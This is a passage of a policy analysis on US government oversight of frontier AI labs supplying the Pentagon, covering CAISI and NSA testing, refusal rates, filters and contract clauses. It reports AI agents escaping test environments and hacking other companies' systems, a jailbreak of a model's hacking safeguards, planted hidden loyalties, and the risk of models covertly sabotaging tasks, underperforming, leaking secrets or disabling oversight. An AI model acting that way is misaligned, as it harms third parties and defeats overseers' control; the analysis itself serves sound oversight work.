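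Unlike either of these groups, intelligence agencies may learn of a foreign plot before anyone finds the poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne recommend a center where labs and agencies would exchange such warnings. They also want the government to fund research on detection, which they call badly underdeveloped. A rule requiring labs to report tampering could apply to all of them, whether or not they supply the military. Anthropic's legislative proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), would classify malicious changes to a model's weights as a critical safety incident, as it would theft of the weights.

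Insiders are the hardest threat to guard against. An employee with enough access, or a chief executive, could train a hidden loyalty into a model. Anthropic's policy recommends that, once models can automate AI research, labs have controls that even their chief executive can't get around. Outside testers with clearances could check for tampering by a lab's leaders, which is an argument for closer ties with the state. That check would be weaker if the model were loyal to an official who could influence the testers.

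## What the government learns about the models

Outside testers can catch tampering or other hidden dangers only if they have access to the model. Supporters of defense ties argue that working closely with the labs gives the government this access. The government does have a lot of access, but most of it comes through agreements that don't involve sales to the military.

Two federal bodies test frontier models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests them under agreements with the labs. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, leads a second program under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The Pentagon also gets briefings from its suppliers under the July 2025 contracts, and it checks each version of a model before installing it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, is a useful comparison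 because it tests models without buying them for the armed forces.

| Channel | Who examines the model | Which version | When | What officials can do about a bad result | Needs a defense contract? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | CAISI, with staff from other agencies | Often one with reduced safeguards or none | Before and after release | Tell the lab and other agencies | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA and other agencies | Models with strong hacking abilities | Up to 30 days before the first outside users get the model | Help choose those first users | No |
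| Contract briefings | The lab itself | Current and future models, as the lab describes them | During the contract | Change their own plans or purchases | Yes |
| Checks before installation | The Pentagon and its cloud providers | The government variant | Before it goes onto a military network | Refuse to install it | Yes |
| British AISI | AISI | Mostly unreleased models | Usually before release | Publish findings | No |

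### Testing at the Commerce Department

CAISI, which is part of the federal standards agency NIST, was working with labs before they had Pentagon contracts. Its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

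Labs often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then see what someone who stole the model or got around its safeguards could get out of it, whereas tests of the public version mostly show how well the refusals and filters work. Officials from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, so an expert could check a model's answers against classified information about weapons design, for example.

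CAISI can tell the lab what it found, but the agreements leave any changes up to the lab. The public may learn very little. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, says the early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided no public transparency about the tests. After Trump signed his order, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported doubts about whether CAISI could still share its findings publicly.

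Anthropic's experience is the best evidence that this testing doesn't depend on defense work. In May, two months after Hegseth's designation, a spokesperson told Axios that CAISI's partnership with Anthropic was "ongoing", and in June CAISI tested the safeguards on the company's newest model. That same month, while suing the Pentagon, Anthropic offered the government more help in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), promising early access to models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for joint research.

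### The NSA's secret benchmarks

The tests under Trump's order measure only hacking ability. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A lab can ask whether a model it is developing qualifies. If it does, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before the first outside companies get it, and the lab and the government choose those companies together. Under the order, none of this may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

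The benchmarks and the threshold are classified, and the White House has kept the rest of the framework private, so outsiders can't check even simple details. For example, the order sets a maximum of 30 days, but SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that companies would have to give the government access at least 30 days before public release. Both could be true, because the order's period ends when the first partners get the model, not at public release.

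A model could pass the NSA's hacking tests and still help someone make a biological weapon or deceive its users. The Congressional Research Service adds that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short to find the risks. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), citing Axios, reports that the review applies only to closed models. That would leave out open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which the Pentagon uses.

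The NSA may also want strong hacking models for its own work, if it is using Anthropic's Mythos, as Breaking Defense noted in May. That work gives it expertise and a reason to examine the models closely, but may also make it reluctant to tell the public what they can do. The Congressional Research Service also warns that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems creates a target for attackers.

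In May, the administration was discussing a plan under which the Pentagon would lead safety testing of AI that federal, state and local governments deploy, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The June order contains no such requirement.

### Two releases that changed

In June 2026 the government changed how two models reached the public. It used no defense contract in either case.

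Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against hacking requests, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was available only to trusted partners. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 to get past its safeguards, and used it to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the ban as the first known use of export-control powers of its kind.

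Accounts differ on how serious the finding was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic says the technique exposed only routine defensive work. In its tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws when given the same tasks, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, at a time when it wanted its product back on sale.

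Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Government testers therefore helped check the fix for a vulnerability that other companies had found. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the controls ended on 30 June and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change.

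OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a better example of officials acting on what they learned before a release. The White House had been able to preview the model's abilities, and in late June two of its offices asked OpenAI to limit the model at first to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant agencies had tested and approved it. OpenAI restricted the release on 26 June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026), although Altman told his staff that this was "not our preferred long term model".

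These cases make "voluntary" testing look less voluntary, because a lab that turns down a review now knows that the Commerce Department can cut off its foreign customers overnight. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that the labs would need explicit government approval for their lists of early users of hacking models, but CNBC quoted an official at the White House who denied that the government approves releases of AI models. The television station KEYT reported that companies weren't sure which agency was in charge, since the request to OpenAI came from the White House and the order to Anthropic came from the Commerce Department.

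Officials and labs also had no agreed way to decide when a jailbreak is serious enough to stop a release. Anthropic has started drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to discover. Such a scale might have shortened the argument over Fable 5. But some of the companies drafting it would have their own models assessed with it, so the government would need testers who can score jailbreaks themselves.

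### After the agents broke out

In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Anthropic also disclosed break-ins, and in August Meta became the third major lab to report one, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Irregular, an outside testing company, had made a configuration error that gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 internet access. The model found a flaw in another company's service and made unauthorized changes to that company's systems.

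Members of Congress responded by calling for a sort of government-controlled "kill-switch". On 4 August, White House officials met the labs to go over the new testing framework. The June order had already set the deadline for the framework, so the meeting was not necessarily a response to the break-ins, though it looked like one. The framework is also poorly suited to the problem, because the break-ins happened while companies were running tests, and a government review shortly before release provides no oversight of those tests.

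Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that officials told the companies at the meeting they would not publish the framework, though they planned a public event to promote it. Hours later, OpenAI reported two more security breaches. The next day, Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported that lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy while the companies pitched ideas to keep their federal contracts. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

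Critics who agree on little else disliked the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, from the AI Now Institute, objects that only the participating companies know the details. Adam Thierer, who opposes government control of AI, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". Industry figures worried that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

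A White House official defended the decision in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), saying that information doesn't have to be public just because it is unclassified. A Semafor columnist thought the government wasn't hiding much, because it didn't have a developed system yet. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since a lab that knew them could train a model to pass. It is harder to see the danger in publishing how long a review lasts or what happens when a model fails.

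In October, CAISI, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, published guidance that deals with the break-ins more directly. By then CAISI had a new name, because Trump had ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The ten practices cover incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that get around its operator's controls. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies advise companies to:

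- let agents reach only approved parts of the network
- plant decoys that reveal when an agent has gone out of bounds
- plan in advance how to shut agents down
- report incidents and near misses to CAISI and the NSA

This guidance covers the right stage because it is aimed at powerful agents that companies test before release, often with reduced safeguards. Government testers should probably follow it too, since the labs often give CAISI models in that state. But the guidance is voluntary, and so is the White House accord that six companies signed in September. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord names no agency to supervise them. Officials will hear about the next near miss only if a lab chooses to tell them or a law requires it.

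### The British comparison

AISI gets early access to models under voluntary agreements with the major developers. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and has published research on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Outsiders can read and criticize published research like this, but not the NSA's classified benchmarks.

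Events in September 2026 showed how easily AISI could lose its access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on the 1st and gave it to no organization outside the US. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report summarized in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An unnamed US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". ITPro asked both labs to confirm the report but got no reply (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

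*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites press reports that the White House had reversed course by 11 October. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, then said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

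AISI's access rose and fell with Britain's relationship with Washington. Nothing in these accounts suggests that buying more models for the British military would have helped. American testers have a more secure position because the labs are American companies under American law, which would be true even if the Pentagon bought nothing from them.

### What the Pentagon learns as a customer

Under the Pentagon contracts, the Pentagon and the labs share information with each other. The Pentagon can give labs test questions based on military tasks, so the labs can measure their own models. Labs give feedback on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI, "to ensure that AI capabilities can be delivered and scaled". Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on the responsible use of AI. The labs' forecasts of the dangers of future models are supposed to help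 the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise".

Khlaaf, who sees a conflict of interest in these forecasts, told The Intercept that the labs' forecasts so far have little evidence behind them and tend to emphasize risks that serve the labs' interests, such as a supposed arms race. Officials who fear an arms race will probably buy more AI. The feedback on strategy has a similar problem, because a company that sells AI is unlikely to advise its customer to adopt less of it. Even an honest briefing isn't oversight, because the lab decides what to show and officials may not know what it left out.

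The documents The Intercept obtained are contracts, so they don't show what the labs told the Pentagon. A warning in early 2026 that a lab's agents might escape from tests and attack other companies would have been valuable to officials.

The best reply to Khlaaf is that officials can't judge a supplier's claims if they have never used its product. The Trump administration wants many more of them to use the models. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

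But testers at CAISI and AISI also use the models, without the military having to buy them, and CAISI's testers can often use them with the safeguards off. Pentagon users have the advantage of seeing how a model handles real military work over many months, but they use a finished product for ordinary tasks, so they are less likely to find a rare and dangerous ability that the safeguards hide.

The checks before installation are the most useful oversight that the government gets only as a customer. If a new version fails, the Pentagon can keep it off its networks, which gives a supplier that wants to keep a large customer a reason to fix the fault. But the checks don't stop the lab from releasing a similar model to everyone else. Their quality is also uncertain, since the government's own lawyers told Judge Lin that the models are too opaque to evaluate like hardware.

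Michael expects the companies to do much of the work themselves. Two days after Trump signed the order, he told a conference that he was worried about "cyber weapons" such as Mythos, and that their makers had a responsibility "to be careful and thoughtful about what they're doing" (Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*).

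## Whether government models refuse less, and what that changes

The version of a model that the Pentagon installs may refuse fewer requests than the public version. Officials have a practical reason to want this, because ordinary models refuse a lot of legal, routine military work. The effect on safety depends on which refusals disappear and which other safeguards remain.

### Why an ordinary model turns down military work

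A lab trains its public model to serve people it can't identify. If one of them pastes in a report stamped "Secret" and asks for a summary, the document has probably been leaked, so the lab has good reason to train the model to decline. An intelligence analyst who reads such reports every day might make the same request, and the model usually has no way to check who she is.

Military vocabulary causes refusals too. The Intercept found that the consumer version of ChatGPT wouldn't help rank targets for drone strikes, which is probably what most people would want from a public chatbot. But *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that models also declined questions about the rules on when troops may fire, which soldiers need to know to obey the law. Terms in the questions such as "engage" and "hostile intent" apparently triggered the refusals.

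A lab can deal with this in four ways. It can train the model further on legitimate military requests paired with good answers, which puts the new behavior in the weights. It can adjust the filters, for example so that they ignore the word "target" but still catch a request for a nerve agent recipe, and it can reverse that change without retraining anything. It can add instructions before each conversation explaining that the users are analysts with clearances. These are easy to write, but the model may refuse anyway. Or the lab can change its usage policy, as Anthropic did when it let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis. A new policy changes what customers are allowed to do, but the model behaves as before until the lab changes something else.

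"Refuses less" could describe any of these changes, whether the model has learned to read classified reports or its filters are off.

### What the labs have disclosed

Anthropic was the first to announce government models that refuse less. It says that its Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", which is only one kind of request, and that they went through the same safety testing as its other models. The announcement contains no refusal rate or explanation of how the company produced the change, but it also lists better knowledge of intelligence documents and certain languages, which suggests further training.

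The blogger thezvi (2026) gave a fuller description in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, drawing on public and private sources. He reported that Claude Gov still refused some requests and wasn't a "helpful only" model, one trained to assist with anything. Separate classifiers could also block a request or flag it for later analysis, and Anthropic's engineers helped run the system and could monitor queries, according to the post. Such monitoring is hard to reconcile with the court record, in which Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts. Perhaps engineers on site saw queries that never reached Anthropic's systems. The Pentagon has confirmed that it no longer uses Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, so outsiders may never learn much more about how Claude Gov behaved there.

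The evidence on Google is the clause about adjusting its safety settings and filters at the government's request. The Information, a technology news site, reported the clause in April, and CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster that relayed the report, noted that it relied on one person familiar with the deal. Google told Reuters that it provides access to its "commercial models" on industry-standard terms. If so, the Pentagon uses the same trained model as Google's business customers, and any difference is probably in the settings and filters. The clause doesn't show that officials have asked for a change, and the press reports don't mention a minimum level of filtering that Google could insist on.

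OpenAI says it does not give the Pentagon "guardrails off" or "non-safety trained" models, and that it was "unwilling to remove key technical safeguards" to improve its models' performance on national security work. These statements don't rule out a model that refuses less, since OpenAI could relax some safeguards while keeping the ones it considers key. OpenAI also claimed that other labs had reduced their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. It didn't name the labs, but if it meant Anthropic, the blogger's description of Claude Gov contradicts the claim.

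The public knows least about xAI. The company didn't answer The Intercept's questions about its contract, and by September the government had not released the documents covering Grok on classified networks.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

An expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 contract, labeled P00003 and released by the government, seems to contradict the company's assurance. Under it, OpenAI would test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets", and a definition describes these models as having "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper that OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026 indicates that the company accepted an expanded version with the same label.

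OpenAI told The Intercept that the document was an early draft, that the company had rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The government's handling of the document made these denials harder to assess. The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and none of the papers it received bears a draft mark. When asked, the Justice Department lawyer on the case confirmed that the document was the final version, but withdrew that answer hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days after that, the lawyer wrote that it was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no date. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing", promised a full explanation, and then stopped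 replying.

A mix-up is plausible, because two versions of an amendment could carry the same number while the parties negotiate, and a records office could release the wrong one. If that happened, OpenAI turned down a term the Pentagon wanted and kept the contract, which is the kind of influence Altman hoped to have. If the lawyer's first answer was right, OpenAI had accepted the clause three weeks before it told the public that it wouldn't remove key safeguards. The 27 February contract for classified networks doesn't settle the matter, because the government blacked out all the text in the section with the same heading.

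The phrase is vague, and the released text doesn't specify which requests the Pentagon wanted the models to stop refusing. Khlaaf told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". But a model that refuses very little can still run behind filters that block the worst requests, so OpenAI could in principle have accepted the clause and kept its safety stack.

### How often public models refuse military questions

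None of the labs' statements about government use includes a refusal rate. Researchers have measured public models instead, and the results depend heavily on the questions.

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions that US Army veterans wrote without help from AI. The main question writer had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. The veterans aimed for questions that troops commonly ask and that a model might consider unsafe. A program searched each answer for phrases such as "I can't", and another AI model then sorted the matching answers into refusals, vague deflections and admissions of ignorance. The researchers counted blank answers separately because those probably came from filters.

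| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |

The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and argues that such models should never refuse, so high refusal rates in other companies' models support its argument. Three different AI judges agreed with one another on at least 98.6% of the answers, but no human checked a full set. The tested models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

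The blank answers give a rough idea of how many answers a change to the filters could recover. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it might be up to 13 in every hundred. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, it would be almost none, because nearly all their refusals came from the models themselves. If newer versions of Gemini are similar, Google's promise to adjust its filters would make little difference unless the "safety settings" in the same clause also affect how the model responds.

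A company's attitude to military work doesn't reliably predict how often its models refuse military questions. Altman expected xAI to accept any terms the Pentagon wanted, yet one version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast refused 83% of the veterans' questions when it reasoned before answering, and 42% when it didn't. Teaching a model about military subjects doesn't necessarily make it answer more questions either. EdgeRunner adapted gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, for military use, and both the original and the adapted model answered 3% of the questions.

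Johns and colleagues found far fewer refusals. They wrote 519 multiple-choice questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation, and put them to 21 models. Most models refused none, and the highest refusal rate was 1.7%. DeepSeek R1, which refused about a quarter of the veterans' questions, refused 1.3% of these. The researchers had screened their questions to exclude violent content, whereas the veterans had looked for questions likely to provoke a refusal. The refusal rate an ordinary analyst would see is probably somewhere between the two, but neither test can show where.

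### An invented filter

In a hypothetical case, officials on a classified network send a model 10,000 requests a day, and 10 of these cross a red line. The lab can run a strict filter or a loose one.

| | Strict filter | Loose filter |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests stopped, out of 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Forbidden requests that get through | 1 | 6 |
| Legitimate requests blocked, out of 9,990 | 200 (2%) | 10 (0.1%) |
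| Share of all blocked requests that deserved it | 4% | 29% |

Even with the strict filter, only about one block in 23 is correct, because forbidden requests are so rare. An officer whose request is blocked will nearly always have done nothing wrong, and will reasonably conclude that the filter is broken. Switching to the loose filter lets through 190 more legitimate requests a day and five more forbidden ones. That is a good trade only if the average forbidden request does less than 38 times as much harm as the average wrongful block. The strict filter looks better if the wrongly blocked requests are for travel forms, but the loose one might be better if they are questions from a unit under fire.

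Complaints will push the lab toward the loose filter, whether or not it is the better one. Officers know when the strict filter blocks their requests and can call the lab, but people in a database that an official searched illegally probably don't know about the search, so they can't complain.

The lab could let through the 209 requests that the strict filter catches and have someone review them afterward. At two minutes each, the review would take one person about seven hours. Users would not have to wait for an answer, but the reviewer would find forbidden uses only after they had happened. She would also need a security clearance and access to the logs, and that access depends on who runs the servers.

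Some forbidden uses are spread across many messages, while in the example every forbidden request is a single message that a filter could recognize. An official who wanted to build files on thousands of Americans could ask the model to summarize one person's records at a time, and each request might resemble ordinary work. A filter that checks each request separately could miss all of them, and the strict setting would then protect no one.

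### Side effects of retraining

Retraining a model to accept one kind of request may also change its behavior elsewhere. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained to write insecure code also misbehaved on unrelated subjects, for example by claiming that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

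*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect when developers train a model on wrong answers in many fields besides code, and when they train it by reward instead of by example. The paper traces the effect to patterns inside the model that correspond to characters, including a "toxic persona" that narrow training on bad examples seems to bring out.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tested this in four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Strengthening individual patterns made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting the patterns in misaligned models brought their behavior nearly back to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text that matched the patterns and found stories about villains and domination. A model can apparently learn these characters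 from ordinary human writing before anyone retrains it.

Misalignment caused by narrow training spreads unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used the model's internal activity before that training to partly predict where misalignment would appear. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment carries over strongly to a new subject if the type of task stays the same, and much less if the task changes. If that holds for government variants, a bad habit learned while summarizing reports on one country would probably appear in the model's summaries about another country, but less often in its code.

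All these experiments deliberately used harmful or incorrect examples. A lab that wants its model to read classified reports would train it on good summaries, so the results are only a loose guide to government variants. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a closer match, in which researchers retrained models to refuse less in one area, either cybersecurity or safety, and then measured refusals in seven areas, including privacy, bias, toxic language, and medical and legal questions. Refusals could also fall in untargeted areas, and retraining on safety had the larger effect. Adding a small set of examples from the affected areas to the training largely restored refusals there, while the models still refused less in the targeted area.

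So a lab can probably limit the side effects, but only if it looks for them in areas it never meant to change. For a military customer, the most important of these is privacy, because a model could become more willing to compile personal files without the lab noticing, which would make it more useful for mass surveillance. Anthropic says Claude Gov went through the same tests as its other models, which is a sensible check, but the announcement includes no results. OpenAI says it supplies no "non-safety trained" models, but that doesn't address the problem, because later training can undo some of the effect of safety training.

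### Fewer refusals and control

Fewer refusals may not give the government more control, even if the model seems to do what officials ask. In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, Pistillo and Stix (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, explain that a model can follow its developer's principles faithfully and still conflict with the aims of a government user. For instance, a model that has learned to protect privacy might resist helping with intelligence gathering.

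If such a model refuses openly, the analyst knows it and can use another tool. Pistillo and Stix worry more about a model that hides its disagreement. It might do a task badly on purpose, or leak secret information to the press because it disapproves of what the user is doing. A lab that trained away the open refusals without changing their underlying cause might make concealment more likely. There is no public evidence that this has happened in a government variant, but the possibility is a reason to test for more than refusals.

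Pistillo and Stix want the Pentagon to check models for eight kinds of behavior, including sabotage, lying, deliberate underperformance and attempts to disable oversight. Testers would start in a controlled setting and then move to unclassified, low-stakes work before anything more serious. They would decide beforehand what results to accept. The 2025 prototype agreements let the labs train models on the Pentagon's own data, so the version to test is the one that comes out of that training. Pistillo and Stix suggest that the Pentagon make good results a condition for moving from a prototype to a full contract. They concede that no existing test can prove a model reliable, and that testers can only look for signs that it isn't.

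### Fewer refusals and misuse

Many refusals exist to stop criminals and foreign agents, who ordinarily can't log on to a classified network. Relaxing those refusals there adds little risk as long as the model stays on that network. The remaining risk comes from officials who misuse their access and from thieves who copy the weights.

If the lab reduced refusals by retraining the model, anyone who steals the weights gets a model that already refuses less. If it changed only the filters or the instructions, a stolen copy refuses as much as the public version does. This is a reason to leave the training alone where possible, although the veterans' questions suggest that with some models this would leave most refusals in place.

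When officials use a model, the kind of request it refuses matters more than the number of refusals. A model that refuses almost nothing makes illegal surveillance easier, but one retrained to stop refusing requests because they contain the word "Secret" does not, unless the retraining also changed how it handles privacy. Anthropic's published wording describes this narrower change, and the disputed OpenAI document describes something closer to refusing almost nothing.

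### Fewer refusals and reliability

Soldiers need answers, so fewer refusals usually make a model more useful to them. Johns and colleagues point out that refusals, though rare in their test, tended to come up on serious matters such as when troops may attack or how to treat detainees. But wrong answers were far more common, so an official who judged models by their refusal rates would miss most of their failures. Qwen 3 Next 80B, the model that refused most often, refused 1.7% of the questions and answered about 18% incorrectly or not at all. The best models scored just over 95% without refusing anything.

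A model that hardly ever refuses may also answer when it should admit that it doesn't know. Data from FitzGerald and colleagues hint at this. Their second set has 1,047 questions written by an AI model, and many are unanswerable because they use invented terms or leave out essential details. One asks for the known vulnerabilities of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment without naming the ship. EdgeRunner had altered its own model to refuse less, and the altered version answered 76% of these questions and never responded that it lacked information. Llama 4 Scout, a public model from Meta, responded that it lacked information 12% of the time. EdgeRunner's model probably made up at least some of its answers.

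EdgeRunner reports that the alteration lowered the model's scores on other military tasks by only 2% on average. That figure covers questions that have answers, so it doesn't show whether the altered model invents answers when none exist. An officer who gets a refusal knows that he still needs the information, but he may act on a confident invented answer.

### Fewer refusals and accountability

Anyone with a ChatGPT account can test what the public model refuses and complain if it refuses too little. Only people with clearances can do the same with a government variant on a classified network. The Pentagon responds that officials should decide what the model does because they answer to voters. That accountability works only if someone outside the military can learn what those officials asked for and whether the model would ever have refused.

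The Pentagon itself is getting better access to this information. Its October 2026 guidance on buying "unbiased" AI lets purchasing officials ask suppliers about a model's training, content moderation and safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The rules forbid models to slant their answers toward an ideology, and a supplier has 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that may break them. An official who thought a refusal reflected the lab's politics could perhaps send such a notice. The guidance could help the Pentagon learn a good deal about why a model refuses, while giving labs another reason to train it to refuse less.

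## What safety teams can see and stop after classified deployment

If a business customer starts using a model to write malware, the lab's safety team can usually read the flagged conversations, block the account and tighten a filter the same day. On a classified network the team may be unable to do any of this. Its authority there comes down to five powers:

- approving the deployment, or refusing it, before the model goes onto the network
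- setting the safeguards, which include refusal training, filters and the usage policy
- seeing how people use the model
- suspending the model, for one user or for everyone
- deciding what a red line means when a case is unclear

These powers depend on one another. A team that can't see requests won't know when to suspend the model. If it can see them but has no say over what "mass surveillance" means, it may object to a use and hear from Pentagon lawyers that the contract allows it. A lab can also formally hold a power but lack the technical means to use it.

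The table sets out what is public about four labs' classified work, with the kind of evidence behind each entry.

| Power | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic, before its exclusion | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the deployment | Waited until it thought its safeguards were ready (company statement) | Management signed, and the deal surprised its own researchers (press report) | Chose which agencies got exceptions to its usage policy (company statement) | Unknown |
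| Set the safeguards | "Full discretion" over its safety stack (company statement) | Must help adjust filters when the government asks (press report) | Trained the model, but couldn't install a new version itself (sworn company statement) | Lifted guardrails on unclassified systems (press report); classified terms unknown |
| See how people use the model | Can "independently verify" use (company statement) | Unknown | No (sworn company statement) | Unknown |
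| Suspend the model | Can end the contract after a breach (company statement) | No veto over lawful operations (press report); right to end the contract unknown | No technical means (sworn company statement) | Unknown |
| Decide what a red line means | Limit on weapons follows law and Pentagon policy (contract text) | Unknown | Wrote its own bans and could grant exceptions (company statement, Pentagon's account) | Accepted the Pentagon's terms (press report); wording unknown |

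Only one entry is based on contract text that a lab has published. Press reports quote Google's agreement second-hand. Anthropic's executives made their statements under oath, and the government produced no evidence to contradict them, so the Anthropic column is probably the most reliable.

There is almost no information about xAI. Built In, a technology news site, reported that xAI, OpenAI and Google agreed to lift all guardrails for government users on unclassified systems. OpenAI denies supplying the Pentagon with "guardrails off" models, but its denial concerned its classified agreement, so both accounts could be true.

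### OpenAI's clauses, one at a time

The passages OpenAI published begin by allowing "all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI doesn't identify those protocols. If they include OpenAI's own safety rules, the phrase limits the Pentagon, but if they are the Pentagon's own rules, officials can rewrite them.

If Congress or the Pentagon relaxed the rules, more uses would become lawful and so allowed under OpenAI's contract, unless the company is right that the contract freezes the rules in force at signing. According to thezvi, most lawyers who have commented think it doesn't. He is confident that the surveillance passage doesn't lock in current law, but he sees a better case for the weapons passage, which cites Pentagon Directive 3000.09 by its date, 25 January 2023. Even so, he thinks the directive restrains the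 Pentagon very little.

The weapons clause bars the model from independently directing weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it forbids nothing where no rule requires that control. OpenAI's public red line is broader and rules out directing autonomous weapons at all. The red line also excludes all high-stakes automated decisions, while the contract excludes only those that existing rules already reserve for a human. If the Pentagon dropped a requirement for human control, the clause would probably cover less. The dated reference to the directive may not prevent this, because it is attached to the duty to test weapons systems and not to the duty to keep a human in control.

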